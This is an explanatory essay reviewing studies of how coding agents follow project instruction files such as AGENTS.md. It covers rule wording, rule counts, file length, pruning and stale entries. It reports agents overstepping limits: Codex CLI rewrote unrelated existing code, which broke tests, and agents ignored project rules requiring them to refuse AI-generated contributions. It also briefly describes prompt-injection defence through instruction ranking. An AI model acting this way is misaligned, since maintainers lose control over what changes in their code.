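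Most rules in Zarzycki's census are plain commands. Prohibitions make up 15.8% of the rules in an average project, and 74.0% of rules are stated without a reason. Only 3.5% are vague, though 40.5% of projects have at least one vague rule. Language models classified the statements and often disagreed with Zarzycki about their subjects, so the shares for subjects are less reliable than the split between rules and descriptions.

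Voria and colleagues tested how well agents follow these files by turning instructions from 268 projects into scripts that checked 6,541 commits made by agents. The agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or almost never. If an agent keeps breaking a rule, another session is unlikely to go better, so the rule may need different wording or a check in code.

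### Orders, conditions and reasons

In November, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested wording directly in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*. They took 86 coding tasks from 10 projects and added one rule to the end of each instruction file, requiring a marker comment just below the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways and ran each version three times per task. A run counted as compliant only if every such function had the marker.

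| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you add or modify..." | "Never add or modify... without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two Claude models ran in a different harness from the other two, which may explain part of the gap between them.

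The results in the "if" column count against opening a rule with "If you", but not against stating when the rule applies, as if-then plans do. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that an agent overlooks a conditional rule more easily because it first has to judge whether its own action meets the condition. But the direct order also states when it applies, in the words "every Python function you add or modify". Each style had only one wording, so the particular sentence may matter more than the style.

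An instruction that opens with "When" can work very well. Xu and Wu used one to tell agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation, and to list each disagreement in the final reply. The share of coding choices that matched the existing code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. They did not test the same instruction in another form. Until someone does, it is probably safer to put the action first and the trigger straight after it, as in "Update the changelog before every release".

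Adding a reason to a rule made no real difference to compliance for Claude Opus 5, lowered it by 22 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and raised it by 14 points for gpt-oss-120b. A reason still helps the people who later decide whether to keep the rule. If the reason seems to distract the agent, it can go in the commit message instead.

### Prohibitions against positive instructions

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, advise maintainers to write what an agent must not do instead of what it should do. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on real bug reports, choosing tasks that it had solved in one or two of three trial runs, so that rules had room to make a difference. On 35 of these tasks they started with 18 rules and removed one at a time:

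- Removing any of three rules lowered the pass rate by more than 5 points. All three were prohibitions, against refactoring unrelated code, installing new dependencies and changing unrelated files.
- Removing any of four others raised it by more than 5 points. All four were positive instructions, including "follow code style" and "handle edge cases".
- The remaining 11 made little difference.

The statistics behind this neat pattern are weak. The largest effect, 20 points for the rule against refactoring, amounts to seven tasks. It is the only individually significant result, and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons. If the threshold is 10 points instead of 5, the pattern disappears. When the researchers gave the agent one rule at a time, the prohibition on new dependencies was among the worst, and the agent failed 4 of 17 tasks that it normally solved.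 On a rerun with no rules, it failed 2 of the 17.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that wording hardly matters, because randomly chosen rules did as well as carefully chosen ones (both 63.8%, against 50.0% with no rules). But in their next experiment the agent passed 60.3% with no rules, so much of the apparent gain may be noise. They also measured whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it followed the rules. A team may need the agent to follow some rules, such as one requiring a changelog entry, even if they don't help fix the bug.

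Studies of how well models follow rules show no clear advantage for prohibitions. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) had 12 models work through 60 coding tasks three times each and scored 256 rules. The models broke 23.8% of rules that required an action or set a minimum and 20.8% of those that forbade something or set a maximum, a small difference. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because the prohibition requires the model to suppress a habit. Tsuchida's "never" version did worst on three of the four models, but it is a poor test of prohibitions because it is a double negative that requires an action.

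Some prohibitions seem almost certain to fail as written instructions. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested whether four agents followed open-source projects' policies on AI. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never followed rules to refuse the work or hand it to a person. In most runs they hadn't opened the policy file, but quoting the prohibition to them raised refusals only from 0% to 10% for one agent and not at all for the other three. A rule like "don't refactor unrelated code" only excludes extra work, but a rule against doing the task conflicts with the whole request, so it should be enforced in code.

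An entry that forbids the usual way of doing something should name another way. *AgentGuard* (2026) builds each rule from five parts: when it applies, what not to do, any exception, what to do instead, and the stage of work. This format is much like an if-then plan with an exception added.

### Vague rules and the model's habits

An agent can obey a vague rule and still miss its point. In an example from *ZORO*, one rule required the screen to show changes without a hard refresh by the user. The agent made the page reload itself, which loses the user's place. Another rule required demonstrations of a component's "default and key variants". Nobody had defined a key variant, so the agent wrote only the default one. A better entry would have named the variants. Zarzycki cites a preprint on agent skills in which rules with concrete commands or paths accounted for most of the measured gains.

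Even when a rule is clearly worded, models follow it less reliably if it opposes what they do by default. Huang and colleagues identified the defaults by running tasks without the rules, and used their own judgment where they lacked that evidence. All 12 models did worse on rules that opposed the default, by 5.8 points on average. A language model judged most of the results, and a second judge agreed with it on only 62% of a sample. However, the gap was 13 points among the results that code alone could check, so the effect is probably real. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* found compliance above 99% when a rule matched the model's defaults and a sharp drop when it didn't, however the researchers encoded the rule.

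A maintainer can run a task without a rule to find out whether the agent already does what the rule requires. If it does, better wording can't help much.

### When instructions disagree

A rule may also conflict with another instruction. In a separate test with nine older models and 916 runs, Huang and colleagues put opposite style rules in two places and recorded which one the agent followed. The system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's request tied for first. Tool descriptions came next and skill descriptions last. Only six of the nine models individually showed exactly this order, so it is only a tendency.

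When no rules had been deliberately made to conflict, the models followed 78.6% of the rules in skill descriptions and 79.1% of those in project files. A skill is therefore a reasonable place for a rule unless the instruction file contradicts it.

Contradictions within one file are fairly common. Dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, compiled six faults from 14 practitioner articles and looked for them in the files of 100 popular projects. They used a language model to find four of the faults and checked its findings by hand. They confirmed that 16 files contained contradictions, 14 referred to other documents without explanation, and 58 included rules that automatic formatters or checkers usually enforce. One file told the agent to create new components in two different folders.

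The list is based on practitioners' advice rather than measured harm. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, found that a contradictory instruction in a second file did not detectably change compliance with a simple marker rule. Still, if two rules restrict the same component to different folders, an agent can't follow both, so someone has to choose between them.

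### Five lines rewritten

Suppose an invented billing project has this passage in its instruction file:

```
- Write good tests.
- Follow our code style.
- Don't touch the database.
- See docs/release.md.
- Remember to archive the old invoices.
```

A maintainer could replace it with four entries:

```
- Run `pytest tests/billing` after every change in `billing/`.
  Add a test that fails without your change.
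  Give the test results in your final reply.
- Never run a migration on the live database.
  Use the copy at `db/dev.sqlite` instead.
- Open `docs/release.md` before tagging a version.
  It lists the release steps and how to undo each one.
- Archive the 2024 invoices. Tick each step when it is done.
  Delete this entry after the last step.
  [ ] Copy `invoices/2024` to `archive/2024`.
  [ ] Run `scripts/compare_invoices.py`; it must find no differences.
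  [ ] Delete `invoices/2024`.
```

**Tests.** The word "good" leaves the kind of loophole that *ZORO* describes, so the new entry defines a useful test and names the command. It puts the instruction before the trigger, as in the direct version that Tsuchida and colleagues tested. The request for results is modeled on Xu and Wu's sentence, because their agents reported what they found every time.

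**Code style.** A hook that runs the formatter has replaced this line. dos Santos and colleagues list such rules as a fault, and Zhang and colleagues found that removing "follow code style" raised the pass rate in their experiment. Neither is strong evidence, but the formatter enforces style more reliably than a written rule.

In the original database entry, "touch" could mean anything from reading a table to deleting it. The new entry names the forbidden action and the alternative, as *AgentGuard*'s template does. Agents sometimes ignore a prohibition even when someone quotes it to them, so the maintainer should also keep the live database's password out of the agent's reach.

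**Releases.** The old line is an unexplained reference. The new one includes when to open the document and what it contains, much like the index that helped Vercel's agents find their documentation. The maintainer could also put the path in a comment at the top of the release script, like a label on a cupboard, though only the analogy with clinical practice supports this addition.

The old line about invoices doesn't say which invoices or where they should go. Splitting the job into steps and ticking each one lets the next agent see where to resume if a session ends after the copying, but the only support for this is again an analogy with clinical work. Deleting the finished entry has some support from the tests of PRO-MEMORY, where finished goals left active caused false alarms.

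## Keeping the file short

The rewritten entries in the billing example are clearer, but they take up more than twice as many lines. Whether the extra lines do harm depends on what they contain. Models do much worse when they have to follow many rules at once. The most thorough test of surrounding a single rule with other text detected no harm in files of up to 500 lines.

Clinicians tend to prefer aids that take few operations, such as the NeuroPage pager, which has a single button. This preference is very weak evidence for keeping instruction files short. None of the NeuroPage trials compared it with a more complicated pager, so nobody knows how much its simplicity contributed, and an agent has no device to operate. How many reminders a patient can get before starting to ignore them is a more relevant question, but the NeuroPage trials did not set out to answer it. The evidence for a short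 file has to come from tests on agents and models.

### Many rules at once

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (July 2026) asked five models to write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules, present every time, set the word count range, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule, and an essay counted as perfect only if it followed them all.

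| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Each figure comes from 160 essays, so the two results above zero at 80 rules together represent four perfect essays. No model wrote a perfect essay with 120 rules or more.

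Eliav presented the rules as plain text, prose, a table and markdown (simple formatting marks for headings and lists). No format prevented the collapse. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models and hurt two others, with changes of up to 8.7 percentage points in the share of rules they followed. Eliav advises maintainers who reach about 40 simultaneous rules to split them up instead of reformatting them.

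Requiring an essay to follow every rule is a strict standard, and earlier work instead measured the share of rules followed. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report containing up to 500 required keywords. With 500 keywords, the best of 20 models included 68%. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (Liu, Yang and Zhao, 2026) reports an October 2026 rescoring of the published responses from 24 model configurations. Compliance ranged from 92% to 100% with 10 keywords and from 7% to 69% with 500.

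Those models are now old. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a 2026 rerun on newer ones. The best models may therefore be able to follow hundreds of keyword rules at once, but these are among the easiest rules to combine.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with 1 to 12 rules of 36 kinds. As the number of rules grew, the models still followed rules about including or avoiding a word fairly well. Compliance fell fastest for rules that the model had to track throughout its answer, such as keeping every word within a range of lengths. GPT-5.5 did best, but even it followed all its rules less than half the time once there were seven. Twelve of the models fell below half at three rules or fewer. Some of the rules were deliberately odd, such as requiring a sentence that reads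 the same backwards, so these thresholds don't carry over to project files.

Models start to fail at three rules, at 40 or at several hundred, depending on the rules and the scoring, so no single number can serve as a limit for an instruction file. But real instructions for agents do contain enough rules for the problem to arise. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from working applications and found that they averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints.

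*SWE-IF* (2025) found that when a coding task had three or more instructions, most leading models of the time followed all of them in fewer than half of the cases. They did better when they received the instructions over several turns. This supports giving an agent each rule at the step where it applies, because the agent then has fewer rules to follow at any one time.

### How small failure rates add up

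The calculation for workflows that need several skills also applies to rules. If an agent follows each rule with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all n rules with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.98, it follows all of them 82% of the time with 10 rules and 20% of the time with 80. To follow all 80 rules 90% of the time, it would need to follow each one about 99.87% of the time.

Some test results come close to this formula. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that the number of rules alone predicted how well models did, with an error of about 10%. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, cites that study's figures for GPT-4o with ten rules. The model followed each rule 85% of the time and all ten 21% of the time, close to the formula's 20%. Vasileva also found that failures were nearly independent. The average correlation between two rules' failures was 0.067, where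 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together.

The formula can still be wrong in either direction. It underestimates the share of perfect answers when rules fail together. For example, a model that breaks the rule about the number of sentences will probably also break the rule about what letter each sentence starts with. Both failures then fall in one answer, which leaves more of the other answers perfect.

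Differences between sessions have a similar effect. Suppose an agent keeps every rule in half its sessions and has a 96% chance of keeping each rule in the other half. It keeps 98% of rules on average, but with 80 rules, it keeps all of them in about 52% of sessions, not the 20% the formula predicts.

The formula is too optimistic when rules interfere with each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models up to 20 instructions at once. In one case, GPT-5-mini followed an instruction to answer in JSON, a strict data format, which broke four others, including one that required a heading. Of the 231 instruction pairs they tested, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy together. Among the rest, about 12% failed together more often than their separate failure rates would predict. The average share of instructions followed fell from 96% with one instruction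 to between 20% and 60% with 20. Some of that decline was unavoidable because the researchers combined instructions at random and did not remove impossible combinations.

*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) likewise identifies growing conflict between instructions as an important reason for the decline. Rules can also make each other harder to follow without contradicting each other. Kutomanov cites a limit of 79 characters per line of code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 97% and 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but only 2% and 20% of the time alongside five other style rules.

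Something like this probably happened in Eliav's test. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of essays, which corresponds to about 99.4% per rule. At that rate, it would have written a perfect essay about 60% of the time with 80 rules. It never did, even though the average rule was probably easier in the longer list, where the five structural rules made up a much smaller share.

Rewriting the list recovers only some of the loss. Anand and Chattaraj had a model group related instructions, merge overlapping ones and add a note on which should take priority in a conflict. Across the longer lists, this raised the share of instructions followed by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Vasileva's tests, asking a model to plan its answer first didn't help. Asking it to check its work, or taking the best of five attempts,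 allowed for one or two more rules at most.

### Measuring instruction capacity

When rules all apply to the same essay, adding one also makes the essay harder to write. Kutomanov therefore designed a test in which rules can't interfere with each other:

1. A program produces a meaningless text of one-syllable nouns, ten to a line.
2. It draws up replacement rules, such as "lake" to "stone". None of the replacement words occurs in the original text, so applying one rule never triggers another.
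3. The model rewrites the text, applying all the rules and changing nothing else.
4. The program checks every place where a replacement was due. Each has exactly one right answer and counts as one trial.
5. A statistical model estimates how the chance of a correct replacement depends on the number of rules, the length of the text, the position of the word and the share of words to replace.

Instruction capacity is the largest number of rules a model can be given while still making a chosen share of word replacements correctly. For GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, it was 37 to 38 rules at 95% correct, based on 642,430 trials. It fell to 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing.

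Even with a capacity of 37, the model would apply 37 rules without a mistake only about 15% of the time (0.95³⁷), assuming each rule came up once and failures were independent. Most instructions in these files are also very different from swapping nouns. Kutomanov hopes to use such measurements to calibrate a meter for the load of ordinary prompts. The meter would be useful to maintainers, but it doesn't exist yet.

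### Much text around one rule

McMillan directly tested whether the text around a rule affects how well agents follow it, using 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two software projects. The instruction file required the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the file, agents added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so any use of it with the file was a response to the rule.

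McMillan then varied four features of the files, with 50 sessions for each version. The extra lines covered the usual subjects of such files. These are the results for the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
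| Splitting | One file, two files, two files plus two more in subfolders | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Rule in a second file against comments inside functions | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four features had a statistically detectable effect. In a further analysis, the data favoured no effect over an effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for conflict. The evidence for no effect is weaker for position and splitting, and McMillan could have missed differences of less than about six points.

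The task mattered much more. Agents marked 84% of functions when they built a button and 45% when they reorganised an existing sidebar. Only one task mainly involved changing existing code, so it isn't clear that such work is harder in general.

The odds that the agent would add the marker also fell within sessions, by about 5.6% on average with each further function it wrote. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an agent that started with an 80% chance of adding the marker (odds of 4 to 1) would have about a 69% chance ten functions later.

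The average covers large differences between tasks. The odds fell by about 17% per function when agents built an analytics page, but did not fall steadily when they added a login system. McMillan noticed the pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs a separate replication, although it also appeared in the second project and with Claude Opus 4.6.

In sessions with at least one omission, agents typically first left out the marker at the fourth function but still marked 55% of the functions after it, so they did not simply lose the rule partway through. But a rule that applies many times gives an agent many chances to break it. McMillan's counts imply that Claude Sonnet 4.6 left out the marker at least once in at least 674 of 690 sessions on the three longer tasks. Newer models may be more consistent. Claude Opus 5 complied fully in most runs of a similar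 test by Tsuchida and colleagues, though those tasks may have involved fewer functions.

McMillan's finding on length is compatible with Eliav's because McMillan measured how often agents followed one rule, while Eliav counted answers that followed every rule. Even if agents follow each rule just as often when the file is longer, they are less likely to follow all the rules when there are more of them. Eliav's 80 rules also applied to one short essay, whereas most of the text that McMillan added probably had little to do with the first line of a function.

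Length may still matter in files much larger than McMillan's longest. Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 writing tasks and up to 3,200 entries adapted from real instruction files. With 40 entries, it followed 91% of those that applied to the task. With all 3,200, it followed only 5% of those same entries. Sonnet also followed earlier entries more often. In a file of 800, it followed 14% of the relevant entries in the first fifth and 6% of the rest.

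Cutting background text from a file of ordinary length is therefore unlikely to make an agent follow a particular rule more often. It may still be worth doing, because unnecessary text adds to the cost of every session. The agent should be more likely to follow all the rules that apply to a piece of work if there are fewer of them. A rule about database migrations probably does little harm while the agent is changing a button's colour.

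### Which entries earn a place

A shop with limited shelf space can't stock every product that would sell, because the products compete for customers. Liu and colleagues treat an instruction file in the same way and give its value per session as:

R(S) = Σ pᵢ rᵢ qᵢ(S) − κC(S)

S is the set of entries in the file. For each entry i, pᵢ is the chance that it applies in a session, and rᵢ is the gain when the agent follows it, which can be negative if the rule is bad. qᵢ(S) is the chance that the agent follows the entry, given everything else in the file. C(S) is the length of the file in tokens, and κ is the penalty per token.

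Suppose a file saves 20 minutes of corrections per session. A proposed entry applies in 2% of sessions and saves 10 minutes when the agent follows it, which it would do 90% of the time. The entry would therefore save an average of 0.18 minutes per session, or 0.13 after deducting the equivalent of 0.05 minutes for the tokens it uses. But if its presence makes the agent 1% less likely to follow each of the other entries, the file loses 0.20 minutes of its existing savings, so adding the entry makes the file worse by 0.07 minutes per session.

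Liu and colleagues proved that if an agent can follow only a limited number of rules in a session, the best file has a maximum size, however many candidate rules there are. In their example, the agent follows at most three rules, and the most valuable rule is worth 10,000 tokens per session. The file is therefore worth at most 30,000 tokens per session, and a file longer than that uses more tokens than it is worth.

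They also proved that if new entries did not reduce compliance with the others, the best policy would be to add every entry whose benefit outweighs the tokens it uses, as long as they all fit within the budget. McMillan's results suggest that files of up to 500 lines may come close to meeting this condition. The argument for a maximum size is stronger for files that keep growing, especially when software proposes new entries after every session. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of 1,867 projects in which instruction files more than doubled in length over their lifetime and deletions became rarer.

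In the researchers' own experiment, the best file had 5 or 10 entries for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 20 or 40 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whether the pool had 200, 800 or 3,200 candidates. These sizes are not targets for a real project. When the researchers halved the assumed price of a token, Sonnet's best files grew to 200 or 400 entries. They also filled the files in random order, whereas a maintainer would start with the most useful rules.

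The model is more helpful on how to learn from past sessions. Logs show whether the agent followed an entry in the file, and sometimes whether following it caused trouble. They show that an entry is missing only when something goes wrong without it. Whether the agent follows an entry doesn't show whether the entry is useful, so a maintainer who deletes whatever the agent ignores may remove a valuable rule and keep a harmful one.

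Liu and colleagues work out when it is best to wait for a second sighting of the same problem before adding a rule. Suppose a real gap shows up in one session in ten, and a particular false alarm in one in 500. A maintainer who requires two sightings within 30 sessions will add a rule for the real gap after about 20 sessions on average, instead of 10. A false alarm that has appeared once has only about a 6% chance of appearing again within that window. Waiting makes sense if the delay would do less harm than a useless rule. If the first failure deleted customer data, the maintainer should add the rule immediately.

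### A pruning procedure

Few maintainers can quantify how much each entry helps, but they can still use the model as a guide to what to look for and in what order. The steps below are inferred from the model and the experiments above, and nobody has tested them as a whole.

1. Go through recent session logs. For each entry, note how often it applied, how often the agent followed it, and what happened in either case.
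2. Delete or correct any entry that caused trouble when the agent followed it.
3. Delete entries that describe what the agent does anyway, and those that a formatter or hook already enforces.
4. Move entries that rarely apply out of the main file. Tie them to the files they concern, or put them in a skill and leave a pointer.
5. Merge entries that overlap, and choose between those that conflict.
6. Check what it costs when the agent ignores an entry. If the cost is high, reword the entry or enforce it in code. If it is negligible, delete the entry.
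7. Make only a few deletions at a time, and watch later sessions for the problems that the old entries might have prevented.
8. Add a new entry after the second sighting of a problem, or after the first if the problem is serious.

Liu and colleagues use a Python project with five rules as an example. The table shows how the procedure would work on those rules, using invented results from 50 sessions.

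| Entry | Applied | Followed | What the maintainer found | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run pytest after every edit | 45 | 40 | The tests caught errors in nine sessions | Keep |
| Add a changelog line | 6 | 2 | Users missed a change that broke their code | Keep, and add a check to the release script |
| Use NumPy docstrings | 30 | 30 | The agent did the same in trial runs without the rule | Delete |
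| Never commit to main | 50 | 49 | One unreviewed commit reached users | Block such commits in the project's settings, then delete |
| Always use conda | 20 | 20 | It broke the environment, because the project uses uv, a different package manager | Replace with the uv command |

A maintainer who judged the rules only by how often the agent followed them would have deleted the changelog rule, which it followed a third of the time, and kept the conda rule, which it followed every time.

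## Keeping the notes true

The conda rule in that example was presumably right when someone wrote it. Then the project switched to uv, nobody changed the line, and the agent followed it all 20 times it applied. This is a stale entry, one that was true when written but no longer is.

A developer who remembers the switch will spot the mistake, but a reader who doesn't has nothing to compare the entry with. Suppose an amnesic man's address book lists his brother in Leeds, and the brother phones to say he has moved to York. The man forgets the call and posts the birthday card to Leeds, that year and the next. He would have asked someone for the address if the book hadn't listed one.

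### Patients and their own records

Clive Wearing, an English musician, became profoundly amnesic after a brain infection in 1985. His wife Deborah recalls in Radiolab's *Clive* (2010) that she and others put a diary by his hospital bed and wrote the first lines for him, including where he was. Wearing then filled it with the times at which he had woken up "for the first time". *The Abyss* (Sacks, 2007) describes how Wearing crossed out each of these entries when he recorded the next.

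In an archive recording that Radiolab plays, Deborah shows Wearing an entry in his diary. He agrees that the handwriting is his but insists that he has never seen the book. He felt that he had only just become conscious, and seeing the diary couldn't change that. Sacks points out that people with amnesia can use such evidence, for instance by inferring from their own handwriting that they have been doing something, but Wearing never drew that conclusion.

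Nautilus' *The Confabulations of Oliver Sacks* reports that Sacks's unpublished journals suggest he invented parts of his patients' stories. In this case, though, the recording and Deborah's own account support the main points of his account.

Other patients confabulate, so they might fill a notebook with things that never happened. They produce false memories without intending to deceive, and they usually feel sure of them. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes MG, a patient waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had brought a friend to the neurology department, where a neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too. The friend did not exist, and the radiologist suspected nothing. Most confabulations are this plausible, so only someone who knows the facts can detect them.

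Questioning the patient may not help either. Henry, a patient in *Stranger than Fiction*, had been married for 30 years but said it had been four months. When someone asked how he could already have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also false. He had no reliable memory to check either answer against. If MG or Henry had written these stories down, they would have looked as trustworthy the next day as any other entry.

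So someone else has to check the book. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) summarises a case in which therapists compared the confabulations in a patient's diary with reality and confronted the patient with the differences. The patient improved after 76 sessions over three months, but was also receiving conventional rehabilitation.

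These case descriptions show what can happen to a patient's records, but not how often it happens or whether correcting them helps. The closest trial evidence comes from Triviño and colleagues, who treated confabulation without diaries. Ten patients had nine sessions over three weeks, while ten others waited for treatment. In each session, the patient studied 12 items and tried to recall them. The therapist then pointed out every error and showed the original material again.

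Confabulations on the tests fell from an average of 30.0 to 8.1 in the treated group and rose from 29.9 to 35.5 in the waiting group. The treated patients also gave nearly twice as many correct answers, so the drop was not just a result of answering less. The hospital did not assign patients at random, and the therapist knew who was in which group, but bias alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The trial can't separate the effect of the correction from that of seeing the material again. Triviño and colleagues thought seeing the material mattered because patients then could not doubt the correction.

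To correct an agent's notes, a maintainer also needs the original evidence. The agent often has some of it already, because a file it opens during the task may contain code that contradicts a stale entry.

### How often instruction files go out of date

Many of these files never change after someone creates them. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had a single commit. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) reports 58% for a different set of 6,145 files, but two thirds of those were less than six months old, so many had had little time to go out of date. Popular projects seem to update their files more often. Of the 100 files that dos Santos and colleagues examined, 24 had a single commit and 31 had between 11 and 20. Even so, developers had kept changing the code in all 24 projects whose file stayed the same.

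An unrevised file may still be accurate. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites more direct evidence of stale notes, from a study in which an automatic checker flagged references to outdated code in 23.0% of 356 repositories. Such a checker can detect that a function has disappeared, but not that a team now prefers a different way of reporting errors. The share of projects with at least one stale entry is therefore probably higher than 23.0%, unless many of the flags were wrong.

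Stale entries also appear in projects with plenty of maintainers. Xu and Wu found one in a skill file at Supabase, a database platform. For 13 days after the developers moved the dashboard to version 19 of the React library, the file still said the dashboard used version 18. It also told agents to avoid the newer version's patterns.

### Agents follow the file even when they see the conflict

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, August 2026) describes 39 trials in which agents received a written engineering standard and working code that contradicted it. In every trial, the agents followed the standard on every contested decision, even when it was the worse guide. For example, the standard required them to calculate money with floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, while the existing code used whole cents.

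They then compared a correct standard, a bad one and none at all, with ten trials of each. The agents chose the better form in 100% of decisions with the correct standard, 33% with no standard and only the code to learn from, and 0% with the bad standard. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an out-of-date file is better than leaving it in place. Their figures support that, but they also support correcting the file instead, since agents without a standard followed the convention only a third of the time.

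Xu and Wu studied stale files in more detail in October. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature involved four or five choices, each between two conventions, such as printing progress messages or sending them to a log. The existing code always used one convention, and the instruction file required the other. The request mentioned neither.

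Two coding agents worked on every project, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol. Each did every project twice as it was and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for a total of 320 runs. The added sentence, discussed earlier, was an instruction to give the existing code priority over the documentation and to list any disagreements between them.

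Without the sentence, 90.1% of the choices matched the outdated file. Adding it raised the share that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, as mentioned earlier. The two agents behaved quite differently in other ways:

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex CLI | Codex CLI with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
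| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always noticed the problem. In the 79 runs without the extra sentence where it reported a conflict, 86.2% of its choices still matched the file. Only on choices about money and configuration did it follow the file less than half the time. In one reply it listed four existing modules as violating CLAUDE.md, as if the code were at fault.

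Codex CLI usually followed the file without comment, but in a quarter of its runs it also changed the existing code to match. In those 20 runs, it removed a median of 198 lines from nine files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17. A stale line can therefore damage code unrelated to the task.

The amnesic man with the address book posts his card to Leeds because he doesn't know his brother has moved. Claude Code had the current information and mentioned it, but still used the outdated information.

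### Why the file outranks the code

Xu and Wu attribute this to the training that makes models rank instructions above tool output. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, so it follows the file even when the file is only an old description of the code. The ranking protects agents from prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a web page or document that the agent will read.

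Claude Code also adds an emphatic preamble saying that the file's instructions override the model's default behaviour. The preamble doesn't seem to be necessary, because Codex CLI has nothing like it and followed the file even more often.

This explanation is plausible, and it predicted that agents would follow the file after noticing the conflict and that a higher-level instruction would reverse the result. But the added sentence told the agents exactly what to do, and they might have obeyed it whatever had made them prefer the file. Perhaps models find a convention easier to follow when it is stated in words than when they have to infer it from examples. Mohammadi and colleagues left the cause open, naming authority, the type of source and the order of reading as possibilities. A better test would move the same stale text into a document that the agents open with a tool. If they then followed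 the code, the ranking of instructions over tool output would be the likely cause.

### When following the code is a mistake

The sentence works well for descriptions, which Xu and Wu distinguish from rules. "We use print for progress messages" describes the code, so an agent can check it by looking there. "Run the tests before you commit" is an instruction, so existing code can't make it false.

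Many entries could be either. "Store money as whole cents" may describe what the code has done for years, or it may record last month's decision to stop using floating-point numbers. In the second case, most of the existing code breaks the rule, and an agent with the added sentence would copy that code. Each copy would make the old convention look more established to the next agent, so the sentence could entrench what the team wanted to remove.

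The experiment can't show how often this would happen, because Xu and Wu treated the file as outdated in every project. But their design suggests that agents would have trouble telling whether the file or the code was out of date. Xu and Wu used each pair of conventions in both directions, so in some projects the file required logging while the code used print. A project halfway through a move from print to logging would look the same. Agents followed the code in 91.4% of choices, but this counted as success only because the researchers had decided the code was right.

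The sentence is also in the user's personal file, so it applies to every project the user opens, including any in the middle of such a change. A team could limit the risk by applying the sentence only to entries marked as descriptions. Nobody has tested that version, and agents might misapply it when an entry is hard to classify.

Asking the agent to list disagreements is much less risky than telling it which source to follow. Claude Code listed them almost every time without being asked, but Codex CLI needed the request. Either way, the maintainer gets a list of entries to check, and the reply is a few lines longer.

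### How repeated rewriting damages an agent's own notes

Many systems have the agent revise its memory file after every task, to turn experience into general lessons. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that these lessons often helped at first and then got worse (*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, May 2026).

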